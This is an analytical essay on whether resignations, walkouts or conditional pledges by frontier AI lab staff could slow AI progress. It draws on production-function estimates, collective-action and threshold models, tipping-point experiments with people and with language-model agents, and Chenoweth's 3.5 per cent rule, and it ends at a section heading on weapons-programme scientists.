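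Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They disagreed with its leaders over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. Six of them, including the first-named author, were among the 31 people credited on the GPT-3 paper, so OpenAI lost about a fifth of the people it had credited for its best model. It still released GPT-4 in March 2023, though it might have done so sooner if the six had stayed. Their exit also created a second company that builds the same kind of model, and by late 2025 Anthropic expected to reach revenue of $9 billion a year.

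OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in May 2024 and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that September. Sutskever started the AI company Safe Superintelligence, and Murati started another, Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI still produced 19 notable models in 2025, but that count doesn't show how good the models would have been if the two had stayed. In *Superstar Extinction*, the loss of a star scientist took years to affect the other scientists, and a company could also run for some time on research that people finished before they left.

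In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. They could continue much the same work because Meta already had the chips. People who start companies have a harder time because they must first raise money for computing. Axios reports that many of the new firms focus on areas their founders think others have neglected. Yann LeCun, who had clashed with Meta's leaders over research direction, left to build models that reason about the real world. William Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, leads a company that applies AI to science.

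These founders changed what they worked on, but there is no sign that their old employers changed course. Some of the separations did not last. Meta planned to work with LeCun's company, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had founded Thinking Machines with Murati, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Someone who resigns in protest, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026, may not strengthen a rival, but the employer loses only one person's work.

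Growth makes all these losses hard to see. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that frontier AI companies' total staff doubled or tripled every year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, a company that loses a quarter of its employees is back to its old size in three to five months. The recruits will know less than the people they replace, but an outsider who sees only the company's size and its new models could easily miss the loss.

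### How much work a group takes with it

In a simple model, each employee contributes a share of a project's output, and the shares add up to 1. If employees with a combined share *S* leave, and their replacements contribute nothing for *D* months and then match them fully, the project falls behind by *S* × *D* months.

Suppose the top 20 people on a team of 200 do half the work, and replacing anyone who leaves takes 12 months. If ten people leave at random, the team loses 5 per cent of its output on average, and the project is delayed by about 18 days. If all ten come from the top 20, the team loses 25 per cent and the delay is three months. If the company never replaces those ten and a year of work remains, the project takes 16 months to finish instead of 12.

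The remaining staff may also get less done. If their output falls by 8 per cent, as it did for some of the coauthors in Azoulay's study, the total loss rises from 25 to 31 per cent and the delay to 3.7 months. If the ten who leave are the only people who can run the computing cluster, all work stops, so *S* is effectively 1 and the delay is a full year. The same number of resignations can therefore delay this project by anything from 18 days to 12 months.

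Real companies publish neither the shares nor the replacement times, so people guess. In 2026 a commenter on an online forum estimated how many departures would halve the pace of AI progress, and gave a 75 per cent chance that the number was between 25 and 1,000. The commenter assumed about 25,000 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, roughly double their headcounts, to allow for hiring. The top 1 per cent would be 250 people, and the commenter thought losing the best 100 of them would be about enough to halve the pace. The commenter also said they had no relevant knowledge and were poorly calibrated.

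In the model, that range depends on guesses about how much researchers' contributions differ. If 25 people out of 25,000 do half the work, each must contribute about 1,000 times as much as the average of the others. If 1,000 people do half of it, the ratio is only 24.

Halving a company's research output would take far more departures if its researchers were all equally good. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland roughly assume that output grows with the number of staff raised to the power 0.7, at least between 800 and 4,000 people, to allow for people duplicating effort and getting in each other's way. On that assumption, about 2,500 people would have to leave a company of 4,000 to halve its output.

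Greenblatt and Lifland say the quality of the best researchers matters more than that of the median researcher. They imagine a company with the normal amount of computing power, a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the time and nobody better than today's median researcher. Greenblatt guesses that it would make at most a tenth of the normal progress. Because staff numbers, time and researcher quality all change at once, the comparison cannot show how much of the lost progress comes from losing the best people.

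### Whether computing power can stand in for researchers

The model so far does not include computing power. A company that loses its best researchers might make up for their judgement by testing a hundred ideas where they would have picked the right ten. That works if each test needs little computing power, but the company won't have enough to test ninety bad ideas if each one needs a trial at close to full scale.

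Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one helps little without more of the other. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek with data from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they measured how strongly computing per employee rose in response. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes computing a good substitute for researchers. They then assumed that researchers need to run experiments close to the size of the latest models, and that such experiments have become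 more expensive as models have grown. Under this assumption, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The gap between these results matters a great deal to anyone threatening to leave. Let *K* be the company's computing and *L* its research labour, both set to 1 before anybody goes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of training models, and using that as labour's weight gives

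output = (⅔*K*^ρ + ⅓*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If the departures remove a quarter of the research labour, *L* falls to 0.75.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output lost | Extra computing needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (good substitutes) | 9% | 14% |
| 1 (in between) | 9% | 15% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 25% | No amount is enough |

Losing the ten top researchers who do a quarter of the work would delay the project by about one month if other inputs can substitute for their work, but by three if the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. In the fixed-proportions case, the company also can't avoid the delay by spending more, which should make it much keener to negotiate.

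Both estimates are too uncertain to rely on. With a σ of 2.58, the formula implies that a company with no researchers at all would keep about half its output, so it can't hold for large losses of staff. The data cover only 27 company-years. Whitfill and Wu had headcounts for whole companies, not for research staff, and they assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if this ratio changed much over time, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong. Calculating chip prices differently also lowered the 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and computing mild complements instead of substitutes.

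Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could run experiments that randomly give some teams more people and others more computing. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice as many people or twice as much computing. The answers would also give a company a fair idea of how much a walkout would hurt it, so it may have a reason not to publish them.

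Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as interchangeable, so even a perfect estimate of σ would describe only the effect of losing average staff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. It also lists ways around a shortage of computing power, such as making experiments cheaper or predicting large-scale results from small trials. Losing the researchers who are best at finding such methods would be especially harmful, because the company would then need more chips to get the same results.

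There may also be a limit to what any number of chips can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI can do a fraction α of research tasks and people must do the rest. Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If it is below 1, then even with unlimited computing, research capacity cannot exceed

*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

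Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0.5. The ceiling is then 100 times the human workforce, so 40 people can achieve at most what 4,000 would without AI. If ten of them leave, the ceiling drops to 3,000, and buying more chips will not raise it. A company that is still short of chips would lose less than a quarter of its capacity, because the lack of computing power also limits its output.

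## Models of how a minority moves a larger group

Ten engineers who resign together can delay a project far longer than one who leaves alone, but each may prefer to let the other nine take the risk. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that because everyone gets the benefit of a common aim whether or not they helped, rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for it, even if they all agree on it, unless somebody forces them or offers them a separate reward.

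Suppose 200 researchers would each value a slowdown in AI development at $50,000, joining a stoppage costs each of them $20,000, and each person who joins raises the chance of success by half a percentage point. If all 200 join, they are sure to succeed and each is $30,000 better off. But one researcher's own participation is worth only $250 to her, far less than the $20,000 it costs, so she doesn't join, and neither does anyone else.

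The result changes if she cares as much about her colleagues' gains as her own, because the same half-point is then worth $50,000. Olson thought altruism seldom mattered in practice, though he also said his theory was not much use for studying charities or religious groups. Researchers who fear a catastrophe may be more like those groups than like farmers lobbying for higher prices.

Olson argues that small groups do better because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and organising is easier. Members can also see who is helping, whereas in a company of 5,000 hardly anyone would notice if one person didn't. If one of five cluster engineers keeps working during a stoppage, the other four will notice and may give up, so she has a reason to join.

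The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) replied in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that the effect of group size depends on how the resources an aim requires change with the number of people who benefit. If an aim takes about the same resources however many people benefit, a larger group is more likely to achieve it, because it has more resources and probably more members who care intensely. A slowdown is that kind of aim, because stopping a training run need not take more engineers as the company grows.

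### Thresholds and hidden opinions

People also watch what others do before deciding whether to act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. One of his examples was strikes, since joining one is risky when few others do.

Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins him, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first still breaks the window, but nobody joins him because everyone else needs at least two people to be rioting first.

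The same thing can happen to ten colleagues deciding whether to sign a letter. If their thresholds run from 0 to 9, all ten sign. If a manager hints to the person with a threshold of 1 that signing could hurt her promotion, and her threshold rises to 2, only the organiser signs, even though the team's average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. The organiser can still get all ten signatures by persuading her to sign when he does, because two signatures are enough to bring in the next person and then the rest.

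In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group with thresholds of *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) the share who have joined by stage *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when the two shares are equal. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation just under 12.2, about six people joined. Just above it, nearly everyone did. A staff survey that reported only the average level of concern could not tell these two groups apart.

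Chance also affects the outcome. In Granovetter's model, if crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 was equally common, 51 per cent of them would produce at most one rioter. Two AI companies could therefore recruit equally worried people and see opposite results. Friendships make the outcome even harder to predict. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers in simulations of the original crowd, the most common result in most versions was a single rioter.

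The organiser of a letter usually doesn't know his colleagues' thresholds, and they may also be hiding their opinions. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran distinguished a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from the preference she expresses in public. She can lose rewards and friends by speaking up, but she sacrifices some integrity if she keeps quiet.

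In a hypothetical company of 100 people, 80 privately oppose a release. Being the only one to object would do any of them 10 units of harm, and this falls by 1 unit for every five colleagues who have already objected. Staying silent does each of them 3 units of harm through lost self-respect. Each will therefore object only after more than 35 others have, so nobody objects. If 36 of them objected on the same day, the other 44 would follow.

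Kuran used this idea to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and sixteen months later he was in exile. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's later article on Eastern Europe in 1989, argues that people who hid their dislike of communist governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising.

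Kuran's theory explains revolts afterwards much better than it predicts them. Silence in an AI company could mean widespread hidden opposition or contentment, so an anonymous survey would be more informative than a count of public critics. Kuran also assumes that each person ignores her own effect on the outcome because it is so small. This is reasonable for a citizen of Iran, but if only five employees can repair a computing cluster, each of them can have a large effect.

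### Who goes first

Granovetter assumed an instigator without explaining what produces one. According to Centola (2013), the main problem for later theories is explaining where the first participants come from, since people have little incentive to join before many others have.

In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) describe a critical mass as a small part of a group that contributes heavily while most people do little or nothing. They expect its members to have unusually strong interests or large resources. What this small group can achieve depends on whether early contributions make later ones more or less worthwhile.

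Their example is a neighbourhood that must raise $100,000 for a lawyer to be sure of saving its school. Jones, a homeowner, has $10,000 to give and would lose $30,000 if the school closed. In a case where early money achieves little, his gift raises the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him. But if his gift prompts his neighbours to contribute the other $90,000, he ends up $20,000 ahead. Each gift also makes the next one more worthwhile, so a few determined donors can lead many others to give.

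In other cases the first contributions produce most of the benefit. When one resident of a well-connected neighbourhood reports a pothole, the city may well fix it, and a sixth call adds almost nothing. In such cases the people who care most act first, and everyone else leaves the work to them.

How much each additional participant adds depends on the kind of protest. The first engineer to warn about a specific fault may achieve most of what fifty could. In a walkout, later participants may matter more, since the company can cover for the first few absences but perhaps not for the tenth. A walkout therefore needs some people who will accept a loss before they see any result.

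Oliver and colleagues conclude that no such people exist if everyone has the same interests and resources. AI staff vary a great deal in both. A researcher who has already sold valuable shares can afford to go without pay for longer than a new recruit, and may be harder to replace. It helps if the people with the most savings are also the most worried, but this cannot be determined from the models.

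### Where the 10 per cent figure comes from

People who write about committed minorities often mention a tipping point of 10 per cent. It comes from Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, who modelled how one opinion displaces another through conversation. The model works as follows:

1. Everyone holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At the start, a committed minority holds A and all the others hold B.
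2. A computer picks a speaker at random, and then a listener.
3. The speaker voices an opinion. Someone who holds both picks one at random.
4. If the opinion is new to the listener, she adds it to the one she has. If she already holds it, she and the speaker both drop any other opinion.
5. Committed people take part in these conversations but never change their minds.

A person who starts with B and hears A then holds both. If she hears A again, she drops B, but if she hears B, she drops A. When the committed minority is small, nearly everyone around her holds B, so she usually returns to B.

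Let *p* be the committed share of the population. Among the others, let *a* be the share who hold only A, *b* the share who hold only B, and *m* the share who hold both. In a very large population these shares change at the rates

d*a*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *ma* + 1.5*pm*

d*b*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *mb* − *pb*.

The last term in each equation is the effect of the committed minority. When its members talk to people who hold only B, those people then hold both A and B (−*pb*). People who hold both come to hold only A when a committed member speaks to them or hears them voice A (1.5*pm*).

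When the committed share, *p*, is below the tipping point of 0.09789, the population can settle with B still in the majority. With a committed share of 5 per cent, the equations give a stable state in which about 89 per cent hold only B. Just below the tipping point, 65 per cent still do. Above it, this state no longer exists and everybody ends up with A. A company of 1,000 would need 98 committed people to pass the tipping point.

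A finite group always reaches A eventually, because a chance run of conversations will take it there. The time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the group below the tipping point, but only logarithmically above it, where going from 100 people to 10,000 roughly doubles the time.

The figure assumes that anyone can talk to anyone and that nobody is committed to B. These assumptions fit a company poorly. An AI company has executives who will not change their minds, and many of its employees own shares that may be worth more if the release goes ahead. Xie and colleagues also say their model suits opinions that people lose little by changing, and that threshold models are more appropriate when people stand to lose a lot by switching. Their description may fit persuading colleagues that a release is dangerous, but it doesn't fit getting them to resign over it.

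Other models give different tipping points. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review, reports tipping points between 10 and 40 per cent when people differ in how committed they are. *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013) finds that the tipping point falls when people have fewer contacts. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) could not confirm the 10 per cent figure with a different model, and *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026) finds that the minority required is almost half the population under some conditions. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an online experiment in which few participants switched in any group where planted participants made up less than 25 per cent. Because these results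 vary so widely, an organiser cannot use the 10 per cent figure to decide how many people to recruit.

### Conditional pledges

An organiser can avoid the problem of who goes first by asking for promises that take effect only once enough people have made them. Oliver and colleagues calculate that Jones would have to value the school at $641,026 before it made sense to give his $10,000 unprompted. If he and his neighbours agree to contribute the full $100,000 between them or get their money back, he only has to value it at a little over $10,000. Economists call this an assurance contract, and crowdfunding campaigns that refund everyone if they miss their target work the same way. Such an agreement would also solve the problem of the letter that stopped at one signature, since all ten colleagues could promise to sign once all ten had promised.

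In May 2026 a forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a conditional pledge for AI researchers. If at least *N* employees at each frontier company signed, all signatories would stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The companies would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would check that signatories worked there and keep their names secret until every company had reached *N*.

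Suppose *N* is 50 and *K* is three months. Stopping would cost one researcher $100,000 in lost pay and damage to her career, and a three-month pause across the industry is worth $300,000 to her. The table shows how she would fare.

| What the others do | If she pledges | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fall short even with her pledge | $0 | $0 |
| Need exactly one more pledge, from her company | $200,000 | $0 |
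| Reach the target without her | $200,000 | $300,000 |

Pledging is much safer than walking out alone, which would cost her $100,000 for almost no effect. But she does best if the others stop and she doesn't. If she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that her pledge is decisive and a 10 per cent chance that the others reach the target without her, pledging leaves her $6,000 worse off on average. Olson made this objection to a similar scheme in 1965, and added that requiring everyone's pledge would not solve the problem, because any member could then hold out for a bribe.

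Conscience might persuade an employee to pledge. She should do so if losing self-respect and friendships by working on while her colleagues walked out would be worse for her than losing $60,000. A bonus might also persuade her. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed paying one to everyone who had signed up if the target was missed. In his example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), ten people would each gain $100 from something that costs $800, and it goes ahead only if all ten agree to pay $80. Anyone who agrees comes out $20 ahead if the others agree too and collects the bonus if they don't, so agreeing is always the better choice. He reports in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments, some of which he helped to run.

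A bonus of $7,000 would be just enough to persuade the researcher in the table to pledge. If 300 people signed and the pledge failed, the sponsor would owe $2.1 million, and some people might sign only because they expected it to fail. A pledge to stop work for three months is also harder to enforce than a crowdfunding contract, which collects the money in advance. Each signatory has to trust the others to stop when the day comes.

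That trust requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose 60 people at a company would each stop work if at least 50 did. If a pollster privately tells each of them that there are 60 such people, each knows the movement is large enough but may still stay at work for fear that the others haven't heard. Announcing the number at a meeting they all attend removes that fear.

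The proposed website would publish its counts, which could have the same effect as the meeting. The post gives other reasons for publishing them, namely to show how many researchers would make a personal sacrifice and to let signatories make plans as the target came near. But the website would hide which company each count belonged to. A researcher who saw one company at 49 could not tell whether it was hers, so she would not know whether her pledge would be decisive. An early count of three would also make it common knowledge that hardly anyone had signed, which could stop others from joining. The organisers could avoid that by publishing nothing until a company had reached a respectable number.

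Requiring *N* signatures at every company gives each workforce a veto. If each of the seven companies has an independent 70 per cent chance of reaching 50 signatures, all seven succeed only about 8 per cent of the time. Leaving out the two Chinese companies raises that to 17 per cent. Fifty people are a quarter of those credited on DeepSeek-V3 but under 2 per cent of those credited on Gemini 2.5, so the same number could halt work at DeepSeek and barely slow it at Google.

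But a company outside the pledge can keep working and catch up. One commenter on the proposal estimated that Meta, xAI and other companies they distrusted were two to five months behind the leader. If the pause is shorter than an outsider's lag, the outsider is still behind when the pause ends, and progress at the frontier is delayed by the full length of the pause. If the pause is longer than the lag, the outsider takes the lead, and progress is delayed only by the length of the lag.

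If xAI is outside the pledge and three months behind, a three-month pause is still worth $300,000 to the researcher in the table and costs her $100,000. A twelve-month pause costs her $400,000 but still delays the frontier by only three months, so she should refuse to sign even if her pledge would be decisive. If xAI's staff joined, a twelve-month pause would be worth $1.2 million to her at the same rate, and she would have good reason to sign.

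## Tests of how large a committed minority must be

The models in the last section put the tipping point anywhere from about 10 per cent of a group to almost half, depending on their assumptions. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure it in real groups. They usually plant confederates, people who pose as ordinary participants but follow the experimenter's instructions, and count how many of the others come to agree with them.

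### Calling blue slides green

In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and his colleagues Lage and Naffrechoux ran an early and influential experiment of this kind. According to the education website tutor2u, 172 women, in groups of six, looked at 36 slides, all shades of blue, and named the colour of each aloud. Two of the women in each group were confederates, who called every slide green in some groups and called 24 green and 12 blue in others.

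When the confederates never wavered, participants answered "green" 8.42 per cent of the time, or for about three of 36 slides each, according to the study notes *Moscovici et al. (1969)*. When the confederates wavered, the figure was only 1.25 per cent, or less than half a slide each. A second set of notes, *moscovici et al 1969*, reports that 32 per cent of participants yielded to the consistent minority. Consistency clearly helped, but a minority that made up a third of the group and contradicted what everybody could see failed to win over most of the rest.

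Moscovici also believed that minorities change what people privately think. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested this with afterimages, the patches of complementary colour that people see on a white screen after a slide disappears. Participants' judgements of the afterimage shifted when the confederate seemed to represent a minority, and a second run found the same. But Martin (1995), in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, noted that later attempts had failed to reproduce the result. The shift may have occurred because suspicious participants looked harder at an ambiguous slide. Employees who silently disagree would matter a great deal to an organiser, but the afterimage studies are weak evidence that a vocal minority creates them.

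### Groups that agree on a name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used a task with no right answer. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed them a photograph of a face and asked both to type a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices and did not know how large the group was.

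Every group soon settled on one name. The confederates then all began typing a different one, such as "Mary", and kept to it until the end. Centola and colleagues ran the groups in five pairs of equal size, with less than 25 per cent confederates in one group of each pair and at least 25 per cent in the other.

In the five groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6 per cent of the real participants were using the new name at the end. Others tried it for a while and went back. In the five groups with larger minorities, between 72 and 100 per cent of the real participants switched where confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent of the group, and all of them switched where confederates made up 31 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

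Centola and colleagues had predicted a tipping point near 25 per cent from a model, which they describe in their *Supplementary Materials*. At each step, one person speaks and another listens. An uncommitted speaker uses whichever name she has heard most often in her last 12 turns as a listener. Let *c* be the committed share of the group and *q* the share of all speech that uses the new name. If *f*(*q*) is the chance that the new name dominates somebody's last 12 turns, with ties going either way equally often, the group settles where

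*q* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*(*q*).

The new name takes over only if *c* is above 24.2 per cent. If *c* is 20 per cent, the name at first has about a 1 per cent chance of dominating a listener's memory. The few converts make it slightly more common, but conversion stops with fewer than 2 per cent converted. If *c* is 25 per cent, the chance starts at 3.4 per cent, and each set of converts produces more until everyone has switched.

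The model correctly predicted about 80 per cent of participants' choices. But ten groups are too few to locate a tipping point very precisely. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, which in a group of 24 is the difference between five people and six.

Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point rises with the number of past turns people remember, to about 31 per cent at 25 turns in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) and to 40 per cent at 100 turns in Centola's own simulations. People who have worked in one way for years may therefore be harder to sway than people who have typed a name for ten minutes in an experiment.

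Preferences matter even more. If everyone values the new name twice as much as the old, a minority of under 10 per cent is enough. Centola and colleagues say that a bias towards the old name raises the tipping point only marginally, but that can't be true of a strong bias. If people value the old name twice as much as the new, the equation above gives a tipping point of about 43 per cent. Employees whose shares will gain value from a release may well have a preference that strong.

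### When changing sides costs money

Participants in the naming task had no reason to prefer one name over another. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) gave participants a reason to prefer one option and planted no confederates. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In every round, each student chose blue or green and was paired with a random partner. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, students began to earn more from green, until the whole group would have been better off switching.

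Partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, and it was larger for whoever had made the less common choice. The first people to switch therefore paid most. Let *b* be the benefit of choosing the preferred colour, *p* the maximum penalty and *x* the share of the group already choosing green. A student who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *x* and pays *p*(1 − *x*). One who stays with blue meets a green partner with probability *x* and pays *px*. Green is the better choice once *b* exceeds *p*(1 − *x*)² − *px*², or *p*(1 − 2*x*), which gives a tipping threshold of

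*x* = 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*.

The threshold is 30 per cent if the benefit is 40 per cent of the maximum penalty, and rises to 43 per cent if the benefit is only 14 per cent of the penalty. Andreoni and colleagues expected groups to change over when the threshold was below about 35 per cent and not to change when it was higher. They ran six groups under each of nine conditions.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
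|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Instant news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The groups in the baseline condition stayed with blue even though their members knew that everyone would come to prefer green. When students could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, apparently to avoid the cost of a messy transition. Instant news of others' choices did not help either, and it reduced attempts to start a change, probably because would-be instigators could see how alone they were.

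A poll worked far better. Five of six groups switched after a single poll in the fourteenth round, even though it did not affect anyone's pay. This is the best experimental evidence in this literature for surveying staff anonymously and publishing the result, although a poll that revealed little support could have the opposite effect.

Most of the students who led a change earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to be comfortable with risk and to dislike conforming. A reward for leaders produced more of them, but only half of the groups offered it tipped, because a change also needs people who are slightly less willing to switch early.

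Efferson (2021) commented on the experiment in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* and warned against generalising from tasks such as naming, where people only want to match each other. He added that a tipping point may not exist when a group contains two camps with opposing identities. If engineers who want to ship a model see themselves partly as opponents of the safety team, winning over some of them could make the others more determined.

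*Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations* (2024) reports a later experiment in Madrid with 592 participants in 21 sessions. In a network, 27 participants began with one colour and four, or 13 per cent, with another. From the start, everyone stood to earn more if the whole group agreed on the minority's colour. Groups reached consensus in 14 sessions under one set of rules and 16 under the other three. Even with this shared financial incentive, a stubborn participant could prevent unanimity. The four participants who began with the minority colour were also free to abandon it, so the 13 per cent does not measure how large a committed minority must be.

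*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) says that the work of Centola and his collaborators points to a threshold of 20 to 30 per cent, but notes that the threshold depends on how a group is connected and how its members think.

### The naming task with language models

Tests with software in place of people show how sensitive the required size of the minority can be. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming task with groups of AI agents, each group made up of copies of one of four language models. The agents chose between two letters, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and had a record of their last few rounds. Once a whole group had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always chose the other one.

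The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent. One agent was enough in groups of 48 copies of Llama 3, but groups of 24 copies of Llama 2 needed 16, which is a majority. In groups of Llama 3.1, one of the conventions collapsed without any committed agents.

Much of this variation comes from a preference that emerged during play. Agents with no history chose the two letters about equally often, but after a few rounds they began to favour one. It took many committed agents to overturn the favoured letter but few to overturn the other. An organiser who surveyed people individually beforehand could miss such a bias.

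Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned about this game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents following a memorised script would have ignored the committed minority and kept to the original convention. This is only partly convincing, because a model that had learned about the game could also have learned that committed minorities win it. In either case, the results cannot show how many human employees it takes to redirect a programme. Ashery and colleagues also advise care in using such agents to simulate people.

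### The 3.5 per cent figure

Activists often cite a much smaller figure, 3.5 per cent of the population. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that, in a sample of historical movements, no government had withstood a challenge by that share of its people. The figure counts people who took part in a movement's largest event, such as a march or a general strike. In *The '3.5% rule'*, Robson (2019) told a wide audience that protests on this scale had never failed, and gave the Philippines in 1986 and Georgia in 2003 as examples of successful peaceful protest.

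Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, reports at least one exception to the rule, a movement in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 that failed decisively although more than 6 per cent of the population had joined. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent. The figure is therefore neither a guarantee of success nor a requirement for it, and Chenoweth calls it a descriptive statistic. The encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule* adds that Alexei Anisin has criticised the underlying dataset for leaving out some failed nonviolent uprisings, which would make large protests look more reliable than they are. Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded the dataset and corrected errors.

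People at a march also usually have much broader support behind them, according to Chenoweth, whom Commons Library quotes. If 3.5 per cent of a country is on the streets, perhaps half of it sympathises, and soldiers and officials may be wondering whether to obey. A petition from 175 people in a company of 5,000 reaches the same percentage but may have no such support. The percentage also does not show whether any of the 175 would be hard to replace.

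### What carries over to a company

The naming task is the test most like everyday office life, where colleagues copy each other's habits because it is awkward not to. Whether people raise safety concerns in meetings, or treat a rushed test as normal, depends partly on such conventions. Centola told Research Live's *Tip the balance* that a few more people could be enough to rid an office of sexism. He may be too optimistic, since some people benefit from sexism and nobody in his experiment benefited from the old name. But a quarter of a team, if they persisted, could plausibly change how the team talks.

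The number of people needed also depends on which group the quarter is counted in. A quarter of a company of 5,000 is 1,250 people, but employees do not talk to colleagues at random, and five people in a team of 20 could change that team's habits first. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an earlier experiment by Centola in which health behaviour spread better through tightly connected clusters than through random networks, because people heard the same message from several contacts.

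The experiments are much less informative about where a committed minority would come from. Centola's confederates held out because he had told them to. An engineer who holds out against her employer may be risking her job, whereas a real participant in his experiment had little to lose. In a group of 24 with six holdouts, a participant who kept typing the new name for 45 rounds while nobody else changed would earn about $4.70 less than one who conformed.

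None of these groups had a manager, either. If the six holdouts were employees and the company dismissed one of them, the holdouts would be five of the remaining 23 people, or 22 per cent, which is below the tipping point in Centola's model. The company could do this before the others changed their minds, and it could promote people who liked the old convention. Even if all 24 agreed that a release was dangerous, the executives could still go ahead with it. To stop them, the 24 would need to be willing to withhold work that the company could not easily get from anyone else.

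## Scientists who tried to redirect weapons programmes, 1945 to 1990

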